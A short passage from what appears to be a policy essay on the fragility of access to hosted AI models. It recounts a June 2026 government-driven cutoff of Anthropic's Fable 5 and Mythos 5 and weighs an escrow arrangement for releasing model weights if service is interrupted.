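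An AI provider or its government can cut off access to a model far faster than anyone can postpone a scheduled release. A government directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon in June. It applied only to foreign nationals, but the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days later, while Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that, also in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a small number of approved partners. A hospital system abroad that depended on either Anthropic model would have had no one to appeal to.

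An agreement could combine the two arrangements, as software escrow does. The recipient would use the served model, and the custodian would release the weights only if the service stopped for longer than a set time. The interruption of June 2026 would have triggered the release under a 14-day limit but not under a 30-day limit. A provider could avoid the trigger by making the service worse without stopping it, for instance by answering slowly or refusing more requests. Fable 5 already passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, for safety, and notifies the user. A provider that wanted to weaken the service could send far more requests to an older model in the same way.
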